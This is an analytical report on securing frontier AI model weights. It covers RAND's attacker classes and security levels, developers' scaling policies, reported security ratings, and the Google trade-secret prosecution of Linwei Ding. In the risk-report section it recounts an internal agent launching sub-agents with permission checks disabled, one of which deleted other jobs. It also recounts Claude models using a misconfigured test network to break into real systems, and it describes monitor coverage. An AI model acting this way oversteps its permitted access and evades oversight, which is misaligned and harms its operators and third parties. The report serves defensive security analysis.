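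Two of the AI-specific vectors, distillation and model extraction, do not require access to the weights file. In model extraction, an attacker works out some or all of the weights from the model's answers. The experts' opinions of how hard this is ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The other three AI-specific vectors let an attacker run code by exploiting machine-learning software, tampering with its suppliers or giving a model malicious instructions. Nevo and colleagues thought machine-learning software less secure than most because its developers work fast and rely on a lot of unchecked code.

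### Reading the feasibility scores

The scores, from 1 to 5, show an attack's chance of success. A score of 1 means up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. The scores apply to attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

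Finding and using individual zero-days is one vector that shows how the scores work. Another is candidate placement, in which a state trains an agent and gets that person hired.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The zero-day scores rise early because attackers can buy these flaws. Prices run from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so an OC2 attacker can afford only the cheapest, while a crime syndicate has a wider choice. Candidate placement takes years of preparation and an organization willing to fund it. States can spread the cost by training agents before choosing a target, since many employers look for similar qualifications.

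Nevo and colleagues began building the benchmarks with the rule that a defence against an attack belongs in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that attack. Under this rule, protection against zero-days starts at SL2 and protection against planted employees starts at SL4. A company would therefore need to plan for planted employees if it fears foreign intelligence services, but not if it fears only criminals.

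The researchers adjusted the final benchmarks in further rounds with the experts, so the benchmarks do not follow the rule mechanically. SL2 includes regular searches for flaws and rewards for outsiders who report them. Independent layers of security, the main defence against zero-days, begin only at SL3. Background checks for all employees also begin at SL3, because a company needs them to guard against ordinary insiders, and they would also catch some planted agents.

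A score differs from the chance that the thief gets the weights, because a theft may take several steps or several attempts. If it requires three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the theft succeeds about 34 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. For n independent attempts that each have probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If three intelligence services independently try to place an agent, each with a 50 per cent chance (the middle of the OC4 range), the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent.

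The report also rates some attack vectors as likely infeasible for nonstate attackers but feasible for states, which makes states harder to stop than criminals. Its counts of these vectors are inconsistent. The summary mentions about a dozen, while a later chapter gives eight. In the published scores, nine vectors have a 1 for the three lower classes and a higher score for OC4 or OC5. These nine include armed break-ins, planted employees and investors who use their influence to get access.

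### What separates the levels

SL1 consists of measures a competent technology company takes anyway, such as updating software, using a reputable cloud provider and requiring two-factor authentication.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Only on servers, never on laptops | In a few centrally managed places | In protected setups physically separate from other systems | On a completely isolated network or in purpose-built sealed devices |
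| People | The whole relevant development team may have access | Up to 100 may run their own code with limited output, 50 may work with the weights directly in isolation, and 20 may copy them | Nobody can physically reach the weights alone or in a pair without further approval | Everyone works under supervision |
| Interfaces | Staff need a hardware security key | Software prevents or limits copying | Special hardware handles every outside connection and limits total output | Almost nothing leaves the isolated network without review |
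| Weights in use | No special protection | No special protection | Confidential computing | Isolation, or devices that cannot output the weights |
| Independent layers of security | None specified | Two | Four | Eight |

SL2 mostly means applying basic security practices everywhere. Weights stay encrypted in storage, staff install updates quickly, and an outside firm tests the system. The company keeps a record of who uses the weights and regularly looks for unauthorized copies. But the SL2 benchmark does not cover insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues consider one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

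At SL3, even authorized staff can no longer freely read the weights file. RAND offers three ways to let them work without that access. The developer can provide a few narrow functions, such as sending in text and getting text back. It can let researchers run any code on a secure server but limit how much data comes out. Or it can put the weights on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring electronic devices in or out.

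Limiting output works because weights are so large. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so a thief using one account would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. However, RAND also suggests allowing up to 50 such accounts, and someone who controlled all of them could finish in 20 months. A compressed or partial copy might also be useful, so RAND advises defenders to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are, which would cut the 20 months to two. Elsewhere, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year. For this model, that is less than 10 gigabytes a year, whereas the 50 accounts could take out 600. Limiting output is still a sound idea, but a developer should not copy the example numbers.

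SL3 also adds measures aimed at employees. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights, and training everyone to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in almost 40 per cent of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data. The company gives hired testers employee credentials to try to steal the weights from the inside. It may also leave a fake copy of the weights somewhere poorly protected and wait for someone to open it, though many of the experts doubted that such traps work.

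These restrictions make research harder. Much of the software that engineers use for debugging fails the SL3 benchmark because it needs full access to the weights. Interpretability software, which many safety researchers depend on to study what goes on inside a model, fails for the same reason. They would have to rebuild their tools around the permitted interfaces or work in the isolated room.

SL4 assumes that attackers can defeat software, so its most important protections are in hardware. Engineers can connect the weights to the outside world through cables with limited bandwidth, which a hacker cannot increase remotely. SL3 allows a company to limit output on only some interfaces, but SL4 limits the total across every connection, for example to 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. Staff also remove cameras, speakers and wireless antennas from the machines and fill USB ports with epoxy.

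SL4 also includes confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them. A sealed part of the processor generates and keeps the encryption key, and it decrypts the weights only for approved code. That code may release the model's answer but not the weights or the key. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, but in mid-2024 they did not consider the version for AI chips ready for production. That version also lacked protection against physical tampering.

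An SL4 developer has to give up a lot of convenience. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the requirements, and expects popular machine-learning software to fail a strict review because it relies on so much outside code. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience of attacks by capable states, and the team can veto product decisions.

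The number of independent layers doubles at each step from SL3 because a capable state may have many zero-days (flaws with no fix yet) at once. Two layers may be enough against an attacker with two zero-days, but not against one with fifty. China requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before the company responsible, so its government probably learns of most flaws reported from China before anyone repairs them.

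At SL5, the developer keeps weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. For that use, Nevo and colleagues propose a device similar to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that banks and other institutions use to store cryptographic keys. The box uses a key on request but never releases it, and the proposed device would do the same with the weights.

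Even isolating a network from the internet can fail. Operators of classified US networks run software that tries to contact the internet to check that it cannot. One expert told RAND that unintended contact with the outside happened about 300 times a year on such networks.

### Why the top levels take years

Nevo and colleagues think a developer that prioritises security could carry out most of their urgent recommendations in about a year. These include storing the weights in fewer places, cutting the number of people with access, starting an insider-threat programme and hiring strong outside testers. Confidential computing would be harder. None of this would stop the most capable states, and in 2024 the researchers did not believe anyone could protect a model that interacts with the internet against such attackers.

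Nevo and colleagues estimate that the missing measures might take five years to develop and deploy. Counting from 2024, that would be 2029, about two years after Aschenbrenner expected AGI. Engineers have to design the sealed devices, chip makers have to produce them, and data centres may need a different layout. Some of this work can happen in parallel, so they advise companies that expect to need a high level soon to start on its slowest parts before finishing the lower levels. They also doubt that anyone will build these things unless someone asks for them.

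Like Aschenbrenner, Nevo points to breaches of well-defended organizations. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he cited Iran's secret nuclear programme and most US national-security agencies as examples.

The state can provide several things that a company needs to reach SL5. It knows about attacks that never became public, which many of the government experts say make up the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. Its counterintelligence officers can help monitor staff with access to weights. Its agencies can advise on tamper-proof equipment, and the SL5 benchmark specifies protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence. A company pursuing SL5 will therefore probably become more dependent on the security services, which is securitization by routine in the Paris School's sense.

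The scale is based on the assumption that the threat comes from abroad. Nevo and colleagues note that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations on their own soil, and help from the state does not solve that problem.

### How far to trust the scale

A high security level for weights does not mean that a developer's other secrets are safe. One of RAND's SL3 examples limits a server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. That is far too slow for stealing a terabyte of weights, but it allows about 65,000 words of plain text an hour, far more than it takes to describe a new training method. If Aschenbrenner is right that methods need protection sooner than weights, a developer could reach SL3 or SL4 and still lose its most important secrets.

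Nevo and colleagues also leave sabotage out of the scale, including poisoned training data and attacks meant to shut down a data centre. Some of the measures still help against it. For example, regularly comparing software with a known good copy can reveal tampering.

The estimates are least certain for SL4 and SL5, where the stakes are highest. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and argued only about details of SL3, but they disagreed about basic questions at the two higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They also argued heatedly about whether output limits work at all.

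Nevo and colleagues suggest that their scores understate the threat, since analysts see only the attacks that someone has discovered. This is plausible but hard to test. The same secrecy would also hide failed attempts by states, which would count in favour of existing defences.

Some scores may be out of date. Nevo and colleagues marked all five AI-specific vectors, along with tricking staff and cracking passwords, as ones whose nature could change very rapidly. They expected language models to help attackers write convincing messages to particular employees. The attacker classes could also shift, because they are defined by staff and money. If AI does the work of experienced hackers, a small gang could spend much less than $1 million on an operation comparable to one by ten professionals.

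No test can show directly that a system has reached SL4 or SL5. An inspector can check whether a company has installed a device or trained its staff, but not whether those measures would keep out a thousand people with a billion dollars. Hired attackers may find a weakness, but if they don't, that is weaker evidence that the system is secure, especially if they had only a few weeks and a normal budget. The absence of detected breaches is also weak evidence, since most sophisticated intruders remain undiscovered for years. Nevo and colleagues do not present the benchmarks as a standard or a compliance scheme, and they do not say which level any particular model needs.

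A single security level can also hide differences within a company. RAND considers five settings where a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access and installation on a customer's premises. A developer might meet the SL3 benchmark on the servers that handle customer requests but only SL2 in the research group, where more people need to work with the weights. The company's real level is then SL2, because a thief would target the research group.

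## What OpenAI and Anthropic promise and how reviewers rate them

RAND did not say which level of security any particular model needs, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for deciding this. The companies test what a model can do and promise stronger security once it becomes dangerous enough. These promises were voluntary at first, but the EU and some American states have since added legal duties.

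### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Its main promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic graded these measures by AI Safety Level (ASL). When a model reached certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to adopt the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse by customers, or the ASL-3 Security Standard, which guards against theft of the weights. The thresholds included the ability to give people with basic technical training serious help in making a biological or chemical weapon, and the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

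Anthropic activated both standards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not confirmed this.

The security standard covers criminal hackers, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that use novel chains of zero-days. Version 2.2, which removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, took effect eight days before the activation. The timing suggests that Anthropic was fitting the standard to the defences it had.

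Anthropic originally left out the most capable states because it expected ASL-3 models to add little to what such states could already do. That reasoning has since weakened. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 showed a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading of the company's latest risk assessment. Even a state with its own hackers could find many uses for such a model.

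Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. RAND wants an SL3 system to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, while Anthropic's standard doesn't cover the insiders who would be hardest to stop. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The old version required the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the matching safeguards were not ready. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, those safeguards included security against theft by states. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the new policy drops the commitment to pause and turns RAND's SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

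Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because if it stopped alone, it could fall behind developers who care less about safety. It also relies on RAND's finding about the top of the security scale. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, learn-anthropic.pages.dev's unofficial summary of the announcement, says RAND found that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national-security community.

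This is a reasonable account of why one company cannot reach SL5 by itself. It does less to justify dropping the pause, because the old policy required Anthropic to stop if it could not protect the next model, which it could have done. Anthropic decided that stopping while its rivals continued would do more harm than carrying on with weaker security. Whether that is right depends on how much those rivals would gain if Anthropic stopped.

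Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the fixed requirements with recommendations for the industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap setting out the company's own goals, and regular risk reports. It also provides for outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same structure.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company has completed. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and announced in October that it had. Such a goal is better than a vague promise because outsiders can check it against a deadline, but missing the deadline does not stop the company from training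 or releasing anything.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers February to July 2026. In an appendix on weight security, the company repeats that sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains are out of scope. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can stop such attackers. The table explains the ten controls listed in the appendix.

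| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Slow the copying of very large files |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Prevents one employee from opening them alone |
| Lists of approved programs | Stop a machine from running anything else |
| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless by itself |
| Device authorization | Shuts out machines the company has not approved |
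| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Keep copies out of unapproved places |
| Hourly renewed login for powerful cloud accounts | Limits how long a hijacked session works |
| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in one part of the network from moving freely to another |
| Central monitoring | Flags unusual activity |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations |

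Several of these controls match measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3. The list alone is not enough to determine which level Anthropic meets, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. For instance, a bandwidth limit may cover every route out of a data centre or only the main one.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with weaker security than others. Models improve faster than defences do, so attackers become more sophisticated. And as Anthropic makes legitimate access harder to abuse, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

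The second reason also weakens ASL-3's distinction between criminals and states. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes publicly available software that uses AI to automate each step of a cyberattack, and operators who range from state services to lone individuals. If small groups can soon mount attacks that only states can manage today, some attackers that ASL-3 is supposed to cover will use a method of attack that it excludes.

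Insiders have already misused their access, though not to take weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned about this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

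Anthropic also found that for eleven months it had run all traffic from these labelling companies without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and only the labelling companies had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. A company can likewise list a control for protecting its weights and believe it is working, but have no log that would show otherwise.

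An AI agent can also be an insider. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents. The company discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

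Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters. One monitor checks 25 per cent of significant actions by common coding agents and 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

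In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks after the risk report, Anthropic conceded "a failure of operational security" in its testing of models for hacking ability. An outside firm had misconfigured a test environment, and Claude models used the resulting internet connection to break into real computer systems. Nobody stole weights in any of these cases, but they show that the weak points were contractors, outside testers and unmonitored agents, which a patient intelligence service would also look for.

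### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model. A Critical model would also need them during development.

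For High models, OpenAI listed types of security measure, such as layered defences, restricted access, checks on suppliers and independent audits. It had not yet written security controls for Critical models, and promised to halt development of any such model until it did. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and remained more protective than that competitor.

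Outsiders learn more about a company's security from knowing which attackers it can and cannot stop than from a list of its measures. Two companies could both have layered defences and audits, but only one might be able to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's standard can look worse than OpenAI's because Anthropic says which attackers it cannot stop, while OpenAI lists its measures without saying this.

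In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale and recommended a level for each dangerous capability.

| Company | What triggers stronger security | Security promised or recommended | Position on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until 2026, capability thresholds, with a pause if safeguards were late; since then, public goals and risk reports | ASL-3 | Excludes novel zero-day chains; recommends SL4 to the whole industry |
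| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Listed types of control for High; a halt for Critical until controls exist | Names no class of attacker |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | About SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, SL4 for AI that automates it | Recommends SL4 only for automated research |

Google DeepMind asks for the strongest security around models that can do AI research, the models whose theft Aschenbrenner feared most. Like Anthropic, it says the benefit of these measures depends on other developers adopting them.

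### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said in a dispatch carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report and got no immediate comment from either company. If both people were describing the same assessment, their accounts are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

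Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since examined how both developers protect themselves, made a similar judgement on the record. She told the *Financial Times* that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that SL3 itself is well below what a company needs against China, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Rosen is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the story.

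Anthropic reportedly objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This claim has no stronger source than Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, an article on a Pakistani technology site. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account, instead reports that Anthropic accepted that it must invest more against advanced state threats and called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security. OpenAI replied that security is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some using AI.

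If RAND did work from outside, Anthropic's point about precision is fair. An outsider can read policies and interview former staff, but only the company can verify much of what the SL3 benchmark covers, such as how many people are allowed to copy the weights or whether a bandwidth limit applies to every connection. A reviewer without access could easily misjudge whether a company is just below or just above SL3.

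The objection does not affect the more important finding that neither company is ready to defend against a capable state. Anthropic admits this about itself and every other frontier developer. Its exclusion of sophisticated insiders is also a specific reason to think it falls somewhat short of SL3. OpenAI has published no such admission about its own defences, so the case against it relies more heavily on the two unnamed people, Rosen, and the remark about the industry by Anthropic, a competitor.

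Earlier estimates were similar. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on securing models that companies use internally, described frontier companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, put its fictional leading developer at SL2 in early 2026 and had it working towards SL3. None of these estimates is a measurement, and they may agree partly because people in a small field read one another's work. Even so, nobody in the debate has claimed that a frontier developer has reached SL4.

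### Why companies may spend too little

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that to get beyond SL3, companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These measures slow research. According to UDN, security experts blame poor protection on cost, competitive pressure and a lack of government involvement.

A company also bears only part of the loss if a thief succeeds. Suppose a security measure costs C and lowers the chance of theft by Δp. Theft would cost the company L and everyone else E. The measure pays for the company if

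Δp × L > C

but it is worth having for society as a whole if

Δp × (L + E) > C

In an invented example, a security measure costs $500 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. Theft would cost the company $3 billion and the public $20 billion. On average, the measure saves the company $300 million, which is less than it costs, but saves society as a whole $2.3 billion. Nobody knows the real cost to the public, E, which depends on who steals the model and what it can do.

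The company's loss from a theft, L, may be fairly small when the thief is an intelligence service. The company still has its own copy of the weights, and a foreign agency that uses the model for hacking takes few of its customers. A criminal who sells the model or demands a ransom threatens the business directly. This would help explain why companies protect themselves reasonably well against criminals but largely not against states.

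The structure of RAND's scale also makes it hard to justify spending in stages. One open route can be enough for an attacker to steal the weights, so a company that completes half of the SL4 measures may be hardly safer from a state than before. Because the company pays for each measure as it goes but gets most of the benefit only at the end, a cautious finance department could reject every step even if the whole programme were worthwhile.

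Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Faisal reports that she sees a mismatch between what they say about the danger and what they spend on security. A requirement would remove the disadvantage of strengthening security first, at least among the companies it bound. Anthropic's argument for version 3 also supports a requirement, since a company that can adopt SL4 only if its rivals do too should welcome a rule that binds them all.

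Rosen puts more weight on government help, especially classified threat assessments and expertise. The two proposals complement each other, because a legal duty to stop foreign spies would be hard to meet without knowing how those spies work. Both come from former national-security officials, who may be more comfortable than others with giving the agencies a larger role. American rules also would not bind Chinese developers, so some of the competitive disadvantage would remain.

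### Discoveries that threaten encryption

Two days before the *Financial Times* published its story, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. A joint statement with other American officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The Free Press Journal wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards, but the Reuters account mentions discoveries and no such software.

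Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from a sufficiently large product quickly enough to be useful. Someone who found a fast method could read messages whose encryption relies on this problem. The NSA has not revealed which problems the discoveries concern or how much faster they make an attack.

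Such a discovery is as hard to protect as an algorithmic secret, because it is small enough to leak without exceeding an output limit or for an employee to remember. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard concerns model weights, so a company could comply with it fully and still lose the discovery.

Secrecy offers only temporary protection, since the NSA worries that an adversary could steal the discoveries or make them independently. Replacing the vulnerable encryption would be a more lasting remedy. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, urged organizations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that mathematicians believe even a quantum computer could not solve quickly. Once banks and governments have switched, the stolen method will be of little use against new messages.

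Intelligence services can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have the means, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting it. A diplomatic cable sent in 2026 could still be sensitive ten years later, and replacing the encryption later does not protect a copy that a foreign agency has already stored.

The warning also fits the scholars' sense of securitization unusually well. A security agency declared a threat and asked organizations across the economy to act, but withheld the evidence, with good reason, because publishing the method would help attackers. Outsiders therefore have to trust the agency about how serious the discoveries are, as Leicht feared secrecy would force them to do. In this case, organizations lose little by believing the agency, because security specialists were already recommending the switch to post-quantum cryptography as a precaution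 against quantum computers.

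## The Google trade-secret case and the public record of theft

The security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are judgements about what a thief could do, and there is much less public evidence of actual thefts. The best-documented case is the criminal prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who copied more than a thousand confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while arranging other work in China. Aschenbrenner cited the prosecution as evidence that China was stealing American AI secrets. A jury convicted Ding of theft and economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

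### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read many of the files he took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs.

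Google had data loss prevention software, which monitors what leaves a company's network, but prosecutors say Ding evaded it by making new PDFs from pasted text. Such software often recognizes a protected file by its label or digital fingerprint. The new PDFs had neither, which may be why the method worked.

The estimate of what he took grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files, and the February 2025 version counted more than 1,000. By the hearings after the trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. More than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic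 Espionage*.

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets in the charges into seven categories, all concerning the hardware and software for training and running models. None of the secrets were model weights. Three categories covered the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip, and the machines and software built around it. Two covered the systems Google built to link thousands of graphics processors bought from another company. The last two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

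Stolen weights are a finished model, whereas these designs would help a thief build a data centre but leave them still needing chips, money, training data and good engineers. The TPU designs would be of little use to a start-up that could not get such a chip manufactured. Knowing how to make thousands of chips work as one computer is easier to reuse, and especially valuable in China, where export controls make chips scarce. Ding's start-up planned to sell software that does this. It claimed in one document that it only had to copy and improve Google's platform, then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

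### Nineteen months

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered to make Ding chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding went to China in October 2022 for five months and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

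Google did not notice Ding's uploads until December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

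On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, reviewed his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was nineteen months old. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Google already had many standard controls. It required two-factor login, authenticated each device, logged file transfers and limited network access for staff travelling to China. Its software also compared where an employee's badge and login were used, and alerted the security team if the locations did not match. While Ding was in China in December, he had a colleague scan his badge at the office on three days.

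Several stronger measures might have stopped him or caught him sooner:

- Google could have blocked uploads to personal accounts instead of only logging them. This is harder than usual for Google, because the files went to its own cloud service, which its engineers use for their work.
- It could have shown sensitive designs only on a locked-down remote screen that does not allow copying. An employee could still photograph the screen, but photographing 14,000 pages takes a long time and is hard to hide.
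- It could have given fewer people access. Prosecutors say only staff whose jobs related to the secrets could open them. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports the defence's reply that many of the documents were open to a wide range of employees and contractors. Ding worked mainly on software for graphics processors, so it is not obvious that he needed the internal specifications of the TPU.
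- It could have searched all his past uploads on 8 December, when it first caught him. Prosecutors say he downloaded the secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which puts the download after that date.

The last of these would have been the cheapest, since Google had already collected the logs.

The output limits that RAND recommends for weights would have done little to stop Ding. At 500 words a page, the 14,000 pages come to seven million words, which he could have taken in four and a half days under RAND's example limit of about 65,000 words an hour.

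### Theft without espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of the seven categories, once for theft of trade secrets and once for economic espionage. For theft, they had to prove that he meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that this would harm Google. For economic espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

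Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. In Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, one lawyer says Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial.

The espionage case was difficult because the charged thefts ended in April 2023, but the evidence of a link to the Chinese state dated from late that year. In November Ding circulated a presentation that cited government AI policy. In December he applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and a company memo described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. Judge Vince Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors answered that the December download was part of the same crime. The judge replied that the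 theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August 2026. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

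On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the loss of Ding's career and his possible deportation were enough to deter others. Chhabria thought the offence was too serious for a sentence without prison.

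Even a much longer prison sentence would not deter a thief who expects to reach Beijing before anyone notices the theft. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Ding came within a day of leaving.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

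In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but prosecutors say Ding signed an agreement giving an affiliate of the programme seven per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

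The State Department accused Zhisuan of taking part in or benefiting from a significant theft. That accusation does not require a link to the Chinese government, so the department could act against foreign companies two months after a court had found the link unproven. In January, an FBI official welcoming the verdict had said that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Unless the appeal succeeds, the case is evidence that a single insider can steal from a well-defended company, but it does not support Aschenbrenner's larger claim that the Chinese state has penetrated the laboratories.

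### Other known cases

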